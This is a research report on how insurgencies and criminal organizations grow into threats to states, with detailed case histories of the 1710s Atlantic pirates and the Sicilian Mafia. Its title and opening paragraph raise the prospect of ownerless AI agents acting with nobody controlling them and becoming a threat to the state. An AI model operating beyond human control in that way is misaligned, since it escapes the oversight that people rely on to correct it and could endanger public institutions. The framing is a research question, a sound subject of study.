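# How insurgencies and criminal organizations grow from a nuisance into a threat to the state, and whether ownerless AI agents could do the same

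## What it means for an armed group to threaten a state

An armed group threatens a state when it can hold territory against the state's forces, force the government to change policy, or control public institutions from within. Guerrilla armies, smuggling rings and prison gangs have all done at least one of these, often after governments had treated them for years as a matter for the police. The seven cases in this report range from the Atlantic pirates of the 1710s to the Islamic State, the jihadist group that declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria in 2014. Researchers now ask whether ownerless AI agents could also become a threat to the state. These are AI systems that keep acting in the world with no person or organization controlling them or answering for them.

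### Insurgents and criminals

An insurgency is an organized armed campaign to overthrow a government or take territory from it. The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012) describes it as a long struggle that is as much political as military. Insurgents often use terrorism, but unlike purely terrorist groups, they want to control a population or a territory and its resources.

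A criminal organization is a lasting group that uses or threatens violence mainly to make money. The UN convention against transnational organized crime, in force since 2003, defines an "organized criminal group" much more broadly, as three or more people who stay together for some time and act in concert to commit at least one serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of four years or more, for material gain. UNODC's *Definition in the Organized Crime Convention* (2018) notes that such a group can be quite small. Three burglars could qualify in many countries, so the legal label is not much help in judging which groups endanger a state.

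In practice the two types overlap. Insurgents sell drugs and kidnap for ransom, and the US Government guide includes a category of "commercialist" insurgency, in which the group seeks political power as a way to get wealth. Barnes, in *Criminal Politics* (2017), argues that political scientists should study both types together, because any group that builds up the means of violence is in a political contest with the state, whatever it wants the money for. That seems right about the harm a group can do, but goals still matter for how a conflict ends. A government can offer rebels an amnesty and a place in elections, while it has much less to offer a cocaine exporter beyond leaving the trade alone.

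### Capacity, havens and the nuisance stage

State capacity is a state's practical ability to police, tax, judge and administer its territory. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) divides it into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and guarding borders, by force if necessary) and administrative capacity (making policy, delivering services, regulating commerce). Each supports the others. A state cannot tax people it has no records of, and it cannot pay police without taxes. The paper also distinguishes capacity from the political decision to use it. This distinction is hard to apply from outside, because a government that chooses not to crush a gang can look much like one that is unable to.

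A safe haven is a place where a group can rest, recruit, trade and plan with little risk of attack or arrest. Lamb (2019), in *Ungoverned Areas and Threats from Safe Havens*, a study for the US Defense Department, found havens even in well-governed countries. Some of those countries have legal protections that give everyone, including criminals, freedom of action, and others let particular groups operate as a matter of policy. The US State Department's definition, in the Office of the Coordinator for Counterterrorism's *Terrorist Safe Havens* (2008), also includes "non-physical areas" where terrorists can raise funds, communicate and recruit.

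A group is at the nuisance stage when the state can absorb the harm it does without changing laws, budgets or control of territory. Groups at this stage can be tiny. An excerpt from the book *Violent Politics* (VPM, 2007) puts the whole force of the Viet Minh, the movement that later drove France out of Vietnam, at 34 people when it first attacked the French in 1944. The Greek wartime resistance began with 15 people.

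Insurgents are most vulnerable just after their first attacks, according to the US Government guide, because they have revealed themselves while still weak and half organized. Governments often miss this opportunity by dismissing the attacks as the work of bandits or criminals. Even so, some groups never grow stronger, and the guide describes insurgencies that linger for decades as "low-level security nuisances". RAND's *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007) lists what a small movement needs to grow into an insurgency: an identity that matters politically, a cause that appeals beyond its own members, dominance over rival groups, and a sanctuary from police and soldiers. According to the same paper, the state's reaction is often the most important factor, because heavy-handed repression can win a weak group the supporters it lacked.

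### Three routes to state-threatening power

Holding territory is the most visible way an armed group threatens a state. The clearest sign is a no-go area, a district that officials have abandoned and that security forces can enter only in large formations. Insurgents may run a shadow government there, with its own courts and schools. Holding territory takes many fighters and a population that will feed them or at least not inform on them, and it gives the army a target it can locate.

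Coercing a state takes far fewer people. Violent lobbying is violence against the state or the public meant to change a law or policy, and a group that uses it may not want to govern. Barnes cites the political scientist Benjamin Lessing, who calls such campaigns "wars of constraint" and counts the Medellín cartel's fight with the Colombian state from 1983 to 1994 as one. Barnes also describes how members of the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a Brazilian prison gang, rebelled in more than 70 prisons in 2006 and killed 43 public security agents to influence that year's elections. Violent lobbying works only when the group wants something the government can grant.

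State capture is control from within, in which a private or criminal group controls public decisions through bribes, threats or its own people in office. Ordinary corruption is narrower. A trafficker who pays a policeman to look away gets an exception to a rule, but he captures part of the state if he picks the police chief or has the rule rewritten. Kaufmann recalls in *State Capture Matters* that the idea began as a challenge to the older view of corruption as officials abusing their posts for private gain, because it drew attention to the powerful outsiders who shape the state's decisions. Early work on state capture focused on companies. *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, a World Bank paper on countries leaving central planning, described firms that shaped the rules of the economy to their own advantage while politicians sold them favours one at a time. Criminal groups tend to start at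 lower levels of the state. LASA Forum's *Varieties of Criminal Governance in Latin American Democracies* describes some that have gained legal protection by infiltrating town governments, police forces and courts.

A group can be strong on one of these routes and weak on another because each requires different assets, and those assets can conflict. Controlling territory requires many members, while capturing the state requires money and a low profile, which is hard to keep while using open violence. Barnes argues that a group that attacks the state as a matter of policy cannot have much high-level collaboration with it, since that collaboration would make the attacks unnecessary. Paolo Borsellino, an Italian prosecutor murdered by the Sicilian Mafia, said of politics and the Mafia that "either they make war or they reach an agreement." Barnes places relations between crime and the state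 on a scale that runs from confrontation to integration. In confrontation, each side attacks the other. Next is the far more common pattern in which police enforce the law and criminals try to evade it. In an alliance, the two sides have an understanding that limits enforcement, and in integration, criminals work from inside the state apparatus.

Groups also move along the scale. For more than seven decades, Mexico's ruling party protected traffickers and kept them in check. The party began to lose power in the late 1980s, and its arrangements with the traffickers broke down. After the government's military offensive of 2006, the cartels were killing police, mayors and judges.

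On the poor outskirts of São Paulo, the PCC bans unauthorized killings and settles disputes through juries of imprisoned members. Yet Lessing observes in *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020) that it keeps only a light presence on the ground and that police come and go as they please. This is criminal governance, in which a criminal group rules over residents or prisoners, including by settling disputes and punishing offenders. Unlike rebels, who usually govern zones they hold almost exclusively, gangs govern pockets inside a functioning state. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (2025) uses a 2020 survey in 18 countries to estimate that 77 to 101 million people live with some form of criminal governance. Because the state's forces can usually enter these places at will, though sometimes only with a fight, criminal governance alone does not amount to holding territory against the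 state.

### The arithmetic of growth

Whatever its route, a group grows when recruits and income outpace deaths, arrests, desertions and seizures. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, wrote the human half of that ledger as an equation and fitted it to 150 Mexican cartels:

$$\frac{dC_i}{dt} = \rho C_i - \eta \frac{C_i}{C} - \theta \sum_{j \neq i} S_{ij} C_i C_j - \omega C_i^2$$

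Here $C_i$ is the membership of cartel $i$ and $C$ is the total across all cartels. The first term is recruitment, at a fixed rate $\rho$ per existing member. The second is arrests. The third is deaths in fights with rival cartels, where $S_{ij}$ measures how much two cartels clash. The last covers dropouts and internal splits, which affect large groups more. For 2021 the model gives 19,300 recruits, 6,500 deaths in fighting and 5,700 arrests, for a net gain of roughly 7,000 members. Over the decade to 2022, membership rose from 115,000 to 175,000 despite nearly 6,000 arrests a year.

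In the equation, a cartel's recruitment rises with its size, but total arrests are fixed at $\eta$, the number police and courts can manage in a given period, and are divided among the cartels in proportion to membership. Leaving out rivals and dropouts, suppose a group recruits a tenth of its own number each year and the police can arrest 100 members a year. At 900 members it gains 90, loses 100 and shrinks. At 1,100 it gains 110, loses 100 and grows, a little faster every year. The tipping point is arrest capacity divided by the recruitment rate, $\eta/\rho$, or 1,000 members. A government can raise it by hiring police and building prisons, but the longer it waits while the group grows, the more police it has to hire.

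This is a feature of the model, and real police forces are less rigid. The inputs are also uncertain. No one has a list of cartel members, so Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assumed that cartel members made up 10% of the people killed or missing and 5% of those imprisoned. Varying the resulting totals gives membership estimates from 160,000 to 185,000.

The equation also leaves out money, which pays for recruits, weapons and bribes. Some groups live off a lootable resource, a valuable good such as coca or alluvial gold that small groups can extract or tax without heavy equipment. Others rely on ransom, protection payments or donations from abroad. Steady income lets a group replace the people it loses. If the state keeps seizing its cash, members may leave.

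### What to measure

Five measures apply to every case: members, revenue, territory, officials controlled, and what the state had to change in response. All are imperfect. A count of members depends on whether it includes part-timers and people who help under threat. Revenue figures for illegal businesses are mostly guesses. Territory is easier to map for a guerrilla army than for a gang whose leaders give orders from prison. The officials a group controls usually become known only when a witness talks or a prosecutor wins a case. The state's response is the most reliable measure because new laws, emergency budgets and rewritten constitutions leave a public record. A group that forces such changes is also, almost by definition, more than a nuisance.

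The list does not include the number of attacks. The US Government guide warns that insurgents under pressure may attack more often, or in new places, to shore up support, so attacks can increase even as a group weakens. Killings can also fall without a criminal group weakening. São Paulo went from being Brazil's murder capital to one of its safest cities partly because the PCC restrained killing, so the drop in murders did not mean the gang was in decline.

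### The seven cases

Every group in the table is there because it grew. The table can show how these groups grew but not how common growth is, and any lesson drawn from it alone risks survivorship bias, the error of learning only from groups that lasted long enough to be noticed.

| Group | Starting point | Peak | Main route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic pirates | Sailors out of work after a European war ended in 1713 | Perhaps 2,000 men at sea around 1720; a base at Nassau until 1718 | Territory, in a port with no working government | Pardons, naval patrols and hangings ended the wave by 1726 |
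| Sicilian Mafia | Sellers of private protection, mid-1800s | Political allies from town halls to Rome by the 1970s | Institutions from within; coercion in 1992–93 | Italy's top court upheld mass convictions in 1992; weaker, still active |
| Medellín cartel | Cocaine smugglers, 1970s | Bombings and assassinations before a new constitution banned extradition in 1991 | Coercion, backed by bribery | Police killed its leader, Pablo Escobar, in 1993; the cartel collapsed |
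| FARC (Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia) | A few dozen peasant guerrillas, 1964 | Close to 20,000 fighters around 2000 | Territory | Peace agreement in 2016; splinter groups fight on |
| Mexican cartels | Traffickers under the ruling party's protection | 175,000 members in 2022, as Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate | Local institutions and coercion | Still fighting the state and each other |
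| PCC | A handful of inmates in one São Paulo prison, 1993 | Prison risings of 2006; later, cocaine exports to several continents | Coercion in bursts; rule over prisoners and poor districts | Active and spreading abroad |
| Islamic State | A battered remnant in Iraq, 2010 | A caliphate over millions of people, 2014–15 | Territory | Lost its last town in 2019; survives underground |

A table makes these outcomes look more final than they are. Killing or arresting a group's leaders to weaken it is known as leadership decapitation. The Islamic State lost two leaders this way within about eight months in 2022, yet the Washington Institute still described its core in Syria and Iraq as able to launch attacks and keep its smuggling networks running. Mexico's campaign against the cartels has led to the capture of many kingpins, but AS/COA notes that it is now in its twentieth year.

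## Atlantic pirates and the loss of their havens, 1713 to 1726

Peace in 1713 put tens of thousands of European sailors out of work. They had fought the War of the Spanish Succession in navies and on privateers, which were private ships licensed by a government to capture enemy vessels. Britain's navy alone shrank from about 50,000 men to under 14,000 within two years. The last great wave of Atlantic piracy, which historians have often attributed to this unemployment, did not start until 1716. Wilson (2017), in *Pirates, Merchants, and Imperial Authority in the British Atlantic, 1716-1726*, argues that only local events in the Caribbean can account for the delay.

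The most important of these was the wreck of a Spanish treasure fleet, which lost ten ships in a hurricane off Florida in July 1715. Crews from Jamaica and other British colonies sailed there to recover the silver. Two Jamaican privateers instead raided the Spaniards' salvage camp and carried off about 120,000 pieces of eight, although their commissions from Jamaica's governor, Lord Archibald Hamilton, allowed them to attack only pirates. When Spain's envoy protested, Hamilton warned that a proclamation against the wreckers would keep them from coming home and push them into "desperate attempts". Under pressure from the envoy and from his own enemies in Jamaican politics, he still issued two such proclamations in April 1716. Some 500 or 600 seamen then stayed away from the colonial ports. Late that year Spanish forces drove a community of woodcutters, many of them former buccaneers, out of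 the Bay of Campeche in Mexico, and some of these men turned pirate as well.

Many of both groups gathered at Nassau, on the Bahamian island of New Providence. The colony's private owners had abandoned it after French and Spanish forces sacked it four times between 1703 and 1706, and about 200 families lived scattered across the islands without a government. A few pirates were already there by 1714, working from open boats with about 25 men in each. Thomas Walker, a former judge, tried to stop them. He caught one and shipped him to Jamaica for trial because the islands had no court, but the prisoner bribed the ship's mate and escaped on the way. Walker also talked the governor of Havana out of attacking the islands, which spared the pirates along with the settlers. He fled in November 1715 after the pirate captain Benjamin Hornigold threatened to shoot him. Two years later, according to a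 Philadelphia merchant, nearly 800 pirates were operating from New Providence.

The government in London had plenty of warning. The Board of Trade, which advised the crown on the colonies, drew up a plan to fortify Nassau in 1706 and later argued repeatedly that securing the islands would cost less than driving an occupier out. But interest on debt took more than half of the state's income between 1714 and 1717, and from 1716 to 1718 fewer than a fifth of the navy's active ships served outside European waters. The pirates were also easy to ignore while they mainly robbed Spaniards. Hornigold's crew stopped one English ship and took little except the men's hats, explaining that they had got drunk the night before and thrown their own overboard. By July 1717 the Florida wrecks were yielding less, and crews were plundering British ships from the Carolinas to Newfoundland.

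### Recruits, rules and customers

The usual figures for this wave come from the historian Marcus Rediker. The Lakefront Historian's *Review of Villains of All Nations by Marcus Rediker* (2014) gives his totals for 1716 to 1726 as nearly 4,000 pirates on roughly 80 ships, who captured about 2,400 vessels, or more than four a week. The Wilson Quarterly's *Life Under Jolly Roger* gives his estimates of the number of pirates at sea as 1,800 to 2,400 for 1716–18, 1,500 to 2,000 for 1719–22, and 1,000 to 1,500 falling to below 200 for 1723–26. It puts the total for the whole period at 4,500 to 5,500, well above the book's figure, so all of these numbers are rough. One band of pirates claimed in 1716 that there were 30 companies like theirs, which would make about 2,400 men at 80 to a crew.

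If those totals are anywhere near right, crews were constantly losing men and replacing them. Many recruits came from the ships they captured. Pirates commonly asked a merchant ship's sailors who wanted to join, and sometimes forced men with useful skills, such as carpenters and surgeons. Rediker, in *Villains of All Nations*, traces the volunteers' motives to deadly working conditions on merchant and naval ships. Bartholomew Roberts, the most successful captain of the period, was a mate on a slave ship when pirates captured it in 1719. He joined them, and within weeks they elected him captain.

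Pirate crews averaged about 80 men, and crews of 150 to 200 were not uncommon, according to the economist Peter Leeson's figures for 37 ships, cited in Anti-Dismal's *Governance without government* (2008). In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), Leeson identifies two institutions that kept crews this large from falling apart. The first was a set of checks on the captain. The crew elected him and could vote him out, and outside battle a separately elected quartermaster shared out food and plunder and punished offenders. The second was a set of written articles that fixed each man's share and the rules of the ship. The articles of Roberts's crew gave the captain two shares and an ordinary sailor one. Rediker sees these arrangements as an egalitarian society that sailors built in opposition to the one they had left, while Leeson explains them by self-interest alone. On either reading, the terms would have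 appealed to a merchant sailor deciding whether to join.

Pirates also needed customers, since they could not live on stolen silver and cloth. The historian Mark Hanna's *Pirate Nests and the Rise of the British Empire*, as Wilson summarizes it, shows that England's colonies depended on pirates for much of the seventeenth century and were deeply involved in their business. Open sponsorship had mostly ended by about 1710, when colonial merchants had won legal access to more markets, including the African slave trade. The buying then moved offshore, with traders from Boston, Rhode Island, Bermuda, Virginia and the Carolinas sailing to Nassau with provisions and leaving with cheap plunder. The South Sea Company, which held the British monopoly on selling slaves to Spanish America, complained that pirates paid such "Great Prices" that supplies reached them "from all Parts".

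Officials sometimes shared in the profits too. Hamilton held shares in several of the privateers he commissioned. One seized a Spanish vessel full of silver, a Jamaican court approved the capture, and Hamilton received five bags of the silver, which he later gave up. When he asked the South Sea Company's agents to help seize the privateer, they answered that they could not find enough trustworthy seamen because so many townsmen had a stake in the ship.

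### The pardon of 1717

The British government acted when merchants complained. In May 1717 the merchants of Bristol, whose ships carried Caribbean sugar, petitioned the king for protection. The Board of Trade recommended warships, a pardon and a fort at Nassau. On 5 September the king offered a pardon to every pirate who surrendered within a year, and he later extended the deadline to July 1719.

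A naval captain, Vincent Pearse, reached Nassau early in 1718 and listed 209 men who surrendered to him. In April pirates threatened him and he left. By June he knew of at least 20 men who had gone back to piracy after surrendering, and Wilson thinks the true number was far higher. The offer of a pardon had two faults. It did not promise that pirates could keep their plunder, and some of them told the governor of Bermuda that without such a promise "we have ventured our necks for nothing". It also gave colonial governors no power to issue the pardons. They received that power only in July 1718, and until then a pirate who surrendered got a certificate and had to wait for his pardon. The pardon cost the government very little and did take some men out of piracy for good, but the rest could go back to it while Nassau stayed open.

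### Woodes Rogers at Nassau

The government left the recovery of Nassau to investors. Woodes Rogers, a former privateer, and six partners spent about £11,000 on four ships, 250 men and supplies, expecting to earn it back from 21 years of land rents. The crown made Rogers governor and contributed a garrison company of about 110 men and an escort of three warships. He landed on 26 July 1718. The pirate captain Charles Vane set fire to a captured French ship and fled with about 90 men. About 300 others accepted the pardon.

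Rogers made the pardon work better than other governors had. He asked no questions about plunder, and he gave former pirates, including Hornigold, jobs on trading voyages and as privateers. But the warships left within weeks, disease killed more than half of his best people, and he ended up paying for the garrison on his own credit. He doubted that half of the inhabitants would fight for him if their old pirate friends attacked. They repaired the fort because they hated the Spanish, but Rogers wrote that it was "as bad as treason" to mention keeping out pirates. In February 1720 the inhabitants held off a Spanish expedition of 1,300 men, with the help of a British warship that happened to be in port.

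By early 1719 Rogers had cleared the pirates from New Providence, their main market and meeting place. But crews that refused the pardon moved to North America and West Africa, and Rediker's estimate of the number of pirates in 1719–22 is only slightly below his estimate for 1716–18.

### Courts and receivers

An act of 1700 had already allowed officials to try pirates overseas instead of shipping them to England. A governor had to set up the new courts, so Walker could not use such a court in the Bahamas. The courts let the colonies and the navy quickly hang the pirates they caught, but did not make pirates easier to catch.

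Under a second act, which took effect in 1722, anyone who knowingly traded with pirates or supplied them counted as a pirate too. The act also punished naval captains who carried goods for trade. Wilson found repeated complaints that warships stationed at Jamaica were trading on the Spanish coast when they should have been hunting pirates. It is hard to say how much the act changed. The ban on trading with pirates had to be enforced through local courts, and Chet argues in *The Ocean Is a Wilderness* that the British state had limited authority there and limited sympathy from the colonists.

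### Warships and the defeat of Roberts's crews

Warships were ineffective against pirates for most of the decade. Each main colony normally had one or two, with orders to escort merchant ships. Shipworms ate the hulls, sailors died or deserted, and until 1717 the navy forbade captains to clean their ships' bottoms in the Caribbean, so pirates could usually outrun the warships. In January 1717 Captain Hume of HMS *Scarborough* could attack pirates at St. Croix only because the governor of Barbados paid for extra sailors and Antigua lent 40 soldiers. Hume destroyed two vessels, but most of the pirates escaped, and the pirate captain Samuel Bellamy picked them up.

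Operations that combined naval crews with local money and small boats did better. In November 1718 Governor Spotswood of Virginia hired two sloops, which naval sailors used to kill Edward Teach (Blackbeard) in the shallows of North Carolina. Mewett (2023), in a review of *Suppressing Piracy in the Early Eighteenth Century*, counts this among the most effective actions of the campaign.

The navy's one big victory came off West Africa. Slave traders, both the Royal African Company and its independent rivals, had lobbied for protection there, and the Admiralty sent warships. In February 1722 Captain Chaloner Ogle caught Roberts's ships separately and captured them, and Roberts died in the fighting. At Cape Coast Castle, the company's main fort, a court tried the survivors and hanged 52 of them. It acquitted more than 70 others, mostly because it accepted that the pirates had forced them to serve.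 The authorities hung bodies in chains on the hills, where the crews of passing ships would see them.

The victory destroyed the most dangerous company of pirates then at sea and showed sailors what they risked by joining one. It was the only measurable success against pirates in 1722, although the navy had an average of 24 ships in the waters where they operated. But if Rediker is right, at least 1,000 pirates were still active the next year.

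### Why the wave ended

*Suppressing Piracy in the Early Eighteenth Century* (Wilson, 2021) presents evidence that makes it hard to believe the older account, in which the Royal Navy crushed the pirates in a few short campaigns that ended in trials and hangings meant as a warning. Wilson quotes a writer on the sugar trade who complained in 1724 that the navy had taken no more than two pirates in America in almost nine years. The largest squadron of the period, four warships, went to the Indian Ocean in 1722 because the East India Company had influence in London. Only four pirate crews ever reached that ocean, and the squadron met none of them. According to Jowitt, in *Wilson, Suppressing Piracy in the Early Eighteenth Century*, the decline owed more to colonists and merchants, who lobbied for warships and raised local forces. Wilson concludes that these combined efforts gradually discouraged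 piracy by the mid-1720s but did not eradicate it.

Chet goes further and denies that the Atlantic became orderly at all, since piracy and smuggling continued throughout the eighteenth century. This does not really conflict with Rediker's numbers, because smugglers and occasional robbers could carry on for decades after the big crews had gone.

Wilson seems right that nobody ran a coordinated war on piracy, but only the central government could issue a pardon, pass the act of 1722 or send Ogle to Africa. The steepest fall in piracy came after 1722, when Nassau had been closed to pirates for more than three years, Roberts's men were dead and the new act was in force, so the timing cannot show which of these mattered most. The loss of buyers is probably the best single explanation, because it fits how the wave ended, with the last crews drifting into remote waters where there was little trade.

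### How far the pirates threatened states

The pirates never endangered Britain itself. They controlled Nassau for about two years, but no one controlled it when they arrived, and only one captain resisted when a governor came with a small garrison. They had no political program and wanted little from governments beyond better terms for a pardon.

Pirates seriously endangered trade and weak colonies. Bristol's merchants warned that the Caribbean trade might become "impracticable". In May 1718 Blackbeard blockaded Charleston, South Carolina's main port, for about a week and held hostages until the colony gave him a chest of medicine. Pirates were much more than a nuisance to the Bahamas and, briefly, to South Carolina. The British state, however, could cope with the damage through a pardon, some new laws, one more crown colony and a few ships it could spare from Europe.

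The Atlantic pirates rose and collapsed faster than any other group in this report. They grew fast because every captured ship could supply goods, weapons and recruits. But they produced nothing and taxed nobody, and unlike the Somali pirates of the 2000s, they had no home coast to support them. They also had no organization above the single crew. Nobody could bargain on behalf of the 800 men at Nassau or order them to defend it, so when Rogers arrived, each man decided for himself whether to go home.

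## The Sicilian Mafia and the trials that broke its impunity

The last wave of Atlantic piracy lasted about ten years, but the Sicilian Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, has lasted more than 150, largely because it sells a service that Sicilians will pay for. The sociologist Diego Gambetta (1993), in *Sicilian Mafia*, described it as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection in a society where trust is scarce. *Mafia Insurance Is for Life* repeats a livestock seller's account of how this works. The seller and the butcher each know that the other wants to cheat, so they pay a third man, Peppe, a percentage to guarantee the deal. Peppe's guarantee is worth buying only if both men fear him and neither can rely on a court. The ability to punish cheats also lets a guarantor demand money from people who never asked for his help.

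According to the economist Oriana Bandiera, both Gambetta and Leopoldo Franchetti, who investigated Sicily in the 1870s, argue that the Mafia began by selling landowners the protection from attack that the state did not provide. The break-up of the great feudal estates had also disbanded the lords' private armies, leaving plenty of armed men for hire. Scalia (2016), in *Crime, Networks and Power*, objects that Gambetta neglects politics and culture. The objection is fair, because demand for protection explains why people paid the Mafia but not why governments left it alone for a century.

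### Lemons and peasant leagues

The state was weak all over Sicily, yet the Mafia appeared in some towns and not in others. *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, 2017) traces the difference to lemon growing. Foreign demand rose sharply after the British navy adopted lemon juice as a treatment for scurvy in the 1790s, and the area planted with citrus more than tripled between 1853 and 1880. One Sicilian mayor reported that 1,000 lemon trees cost 2,000 lire to keep and brought a profit of 14,000 lire, compared with 50 lire for 1,000 vines. But a grove took at least six years to become fully productive, and a thief could pick hundreds of ripe lemons in one night.

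Mafiosi guarded the groves, chose the foremen and enforced contracts between growers and the brokers who supplied exporters. A fruit on top of the gate marked a grove as protected. Some growers had no choice about accepting this protection. In 1872 a Dr. Galati, who owned a grove outside Palermo, wrote that a "man of honor" was using violence to force him to sell it. The interior minister demanded a report from Palermo's police chief, and parliament held two inquiries over the following years.

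The study's data came from the second inquiry, of 1881 to 1886, in which local judges named the most common form of crime in their districts. In 51 of 143 towns, the judge named the Mafia. Dimico and colleagues compared these answers with the main crops that mayors reported. After allowing for other crops, sulphur mines and land ownership, they found that citrus raised the probability that a judge named the Mafia by about 20 percentage points. Citrus towns may have differed from others in ways the inquiry did not record, so the researchers also used frost, which quickly kills lemon blossom, to predict where citrus would grow. This method put the increase at 54 points. It assumes that frost affected the Mafia only through citrus, which is doubtful because mild towns also tend to lie near the coast, where there was more trade to prey on. A similar test on a police map from 1900, which allowed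 for distance from the coast, still found a link, but an increase of one standard deviation in the land's suitability for citrus raised the Mafia's strength by only 1.3%.

By 1900 the Mafia had also spread into the wheat-growing interior. *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2019) argues that landowners brought it there to fight socialism. In 1893 a drought roughly halved the harvest, and peasants joined leagues called Fasci (no relation to the later fascists), which demanded higher wages, longer leases and land. By the end of the year the leagues had hundreds of thousands of members. The government in Rome took no decisive action against them until January 1894, when it banned them and arrested their leaders. In the meantime landowners and estate managers turned to the Mafia. The first documented attack came in January 1893, before the drought, when mafiosi started shooting at a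 peasant rally in the town of Caltavuturo. Soldiers then fired into the crowd, and 11 peasants died.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 245 municipalities, using the local severity of the drought to predict where peasants formed leagues. A police inspector had scored the Mafia's strength in each in 1900 on a scale from 0 to 3, and a league raised that score by about 1.5 points. They calculate that the fight against the leagues may account for as much as 38% of the Mafia's strength across Sicily in 1900, compared with 10% for its strength in 1885 and 2% for citrus growing. Rainfall before and after the drought had no such effect, which supports the view that the leagues were the cause.

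The size of the effect is much less certain. The inspector scored each town by personal judgement. Drought predicts the leagues only weakly when every control is included: the test statistic is 6.15, and economists usually want at least 10. A plain comparison of places with and without leagues, using the same controls, gives a gap in scores of only 0.36. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a strong Mafia kept leagues from forming, so this comparison would hide much of the Mafia's response to them.

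The two studies are compatible, since one concerns where the Mafia began and the other how it spread. In both, many of its clients were property owners with influence over local officials. Diego Tajani, a former chief prosecutor in Palermo, told parliament in 1875 that the Mafia was "dangerous and invincible because it is an instrument of local government".

### Votes, building permits and heroin

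Mafiosi returned politicians' favors by delivering votes. They padded the electoral rolls and stood at polling stations, sometimes armed, to walk voters to the booth. The courts posed little threat to them. In 1893 assassins stabbed Emanuele Notarbartolo, a former mayor of Palermo, to death on a train, and an appeal court later used a technicality to free the men convicted of his murder. In the 1920s Mussolini's prefect Cesare Mori imprisoned thousands of people without trial, many of them innocent. The Mafia shrank, but it re-established itself after the Allied invasion of 1943.

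After the Second World War, the Mafia formed close ties with the Christian Democrats, the party that dominated Italian governments until the early 1990s. Statistical studies suggest that it gave the party votes in exchange for advantages in construction. Palermo, which was growing fast, was a case of state capture at the city level. Over a few years around 1960, the city issued about 4,000 building permits, more than half of them to a few front men with no building business. Vito Ciancimino, who ran the city's public works at the time, later became mayor and was eventually convicted of Mafia association.

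In 1963 a car bomb outside Palermo killed seven policemen and soldiers. Prosecutors put hundreds of alleged mafiosi on trial at the end of the decade, but the courts convicted very few. Witnesses were afraid to testify, and the ordinary law on criminal conspiracy was hard to apply to a secret society whose members were often obeyed without having to commit a crime.

During the 1970s, Mafia families set up heroin laboratories around Palermo and shipped the drug to the United States. Heroin brought in far more money than protection and gave the families more to fight over. Starting in 1981, a faction from the town of Corleone, led by Salvatore Riina, killed several hundred rivals, along with some of their relatives and friends. It also took over the Commission, a council of bosses from the Mafia's districts. The Commission's main job had been to keep violence within limits that politicians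 and the public would tolerate, but under Riina it ordered the murders of public officials.

### The murders of 1982 and the law that followed

Pio La Torre, a Communist member of parliament from Palermo, had proposed a law to make Mafia membership a crime and let the state take members' property. Gunmen killed him and his driver on 30 April 1982. The government then sent a general, Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, to Palermo as prefect, its chief representative there. He had led the fight against the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group. Four months later, on 3 September, gunmen fatally shot him, his wife and a police escort.

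Parliament passed La Torre's law ten days later. According to imgpress' *La criminalità organizzata in Italia* (2026), the law defines a Mafia association as one whose members use the group's power to intimidate people into submission and silence. The group's aims need not be criminal in themselves and can include control of businesses, permits, public contracts and public services. Prosecutors could now charge a man with belonging to such a group even if they could not tie him to a particular murder.

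The same law let investigators examine the property of a suspected mafioso, his relatives and his front men. The state could seize and confiscate anything that came from crime or was out of proportion to his declared income. A family can replace a jailed boss fairly easily, but it needs money to pay its members and support prisoners' wives and children. The government must still report to parliament every six months on what it has taken, most recently in the Ministero della Giustizia's *Relazione semestrale al Parlamento sui beni sequestrati e confiscati* (2026).

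### The magistrates and Tommaso Buscetta

In 1980 Gaetano Costa, Palermo's chief prosecutor, signed the indictments of 55 people in a heroin network after nearly all his colleagues had refused. News of his isolation leaked out, and the Mafia murdered him that August. Rocco Chinnici, who headed the city's investigating magistrates, concluded that nobody should work on Mafia cases alone. Following the model of anti-terrorism judges in northern Italy, he set up a team whose members shared what they knew. A car bomb killed him in July 1983, but his successor, Antonino Caponnetto, kept the team going with Giovanni Falcone, Paolo Borsellino and others. They all signed each order so that killing one of them would not stop a case.

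The team still lacked a witness who could explain the organization from the inside. Tommaso Buscetta was a mafioso on the losing side of Riina's war, and the victors had killed two of his sons and several other relatives. Police arrested him in Brazil in 1983, and the following summer he began talking to Falcone. He described the oath of membership, the families, the districts and the Commission. He also said important murders needed the Commission's approval, which gave the magistrates grounds to charge its members with murders other men had carried out.

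### The maxi-trial

The trial opened on 10 February 1986 in a bunker the state had built for it inside Palermo's Ucciardone prison. Prosecutors had indicted 475 people. In December 1987 the court convicted 338 of them, sentencing 19 bosses to life and the rest to a total of 2,665 years. Riina, in hiding since 1969, received a life sentence in his absence.

The bosses had good reason to expect that the verdicts would not last. An appeal court cut many of the sentences in 1990. Judge Corrado Carnevale of Italy's supreme court had overturned so many Mafia convictions that he was nicknamed "the sentence-slayer". The final appeal went to other judges because some suspected him of collusion, a charge of which he was later acquitted. In August 1991 gunmen killed Antonino Scopelliti, the prosecutor who was preparing the state's case. The likely motive was to delay the hearing until the bosses' detention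 reached its legal limit, though the courts have never established who was responsible.

The supreme court upheld the convictions on 30 January 1992. It also accepted that the Commission's members were responsible for the murders the Commission approved. For the first time, the Mafia's leaders faced life sentences that no friendly politician or judge could undo.

### The bombs of 1992 and 1993

Riina first took revenge on a former ally. In March 1992 gunmen shot dead Salvo Lima, a Christian Democrat and former mayor of Palermo. Mafiosi who later cooperated with prosecutors said he was killed for failing to fix the appeal. On 23 May a bomb under the motorway from the airport killed Falcone, his wife and three police guards. On 19 July a car bomb in Palermo killed Borsellino and five guards. The campaign moved to the mainland in 1993, with bombs near museums and churches in Florence, Milan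 and Rome. The Florence bomb of 27 May killed five people, and another in Milan two months later killed five more.

The government sent soldiers to Sicily and cut off most of the jailed bosses' contact with the outside under a strict regime known as 41-bis, after its article in the prison law. Police caught Riina in Palermo in January 1993. They caught his brother-in-law Leoluca Bagarella in 1995 and Giovanni Brusca, who had set off the bomb that killed Falcone, in 1996. Hundreds of mafiosi turned state's witness, helped by a new protection program and by the knowledge that life sentences would now be enforced.

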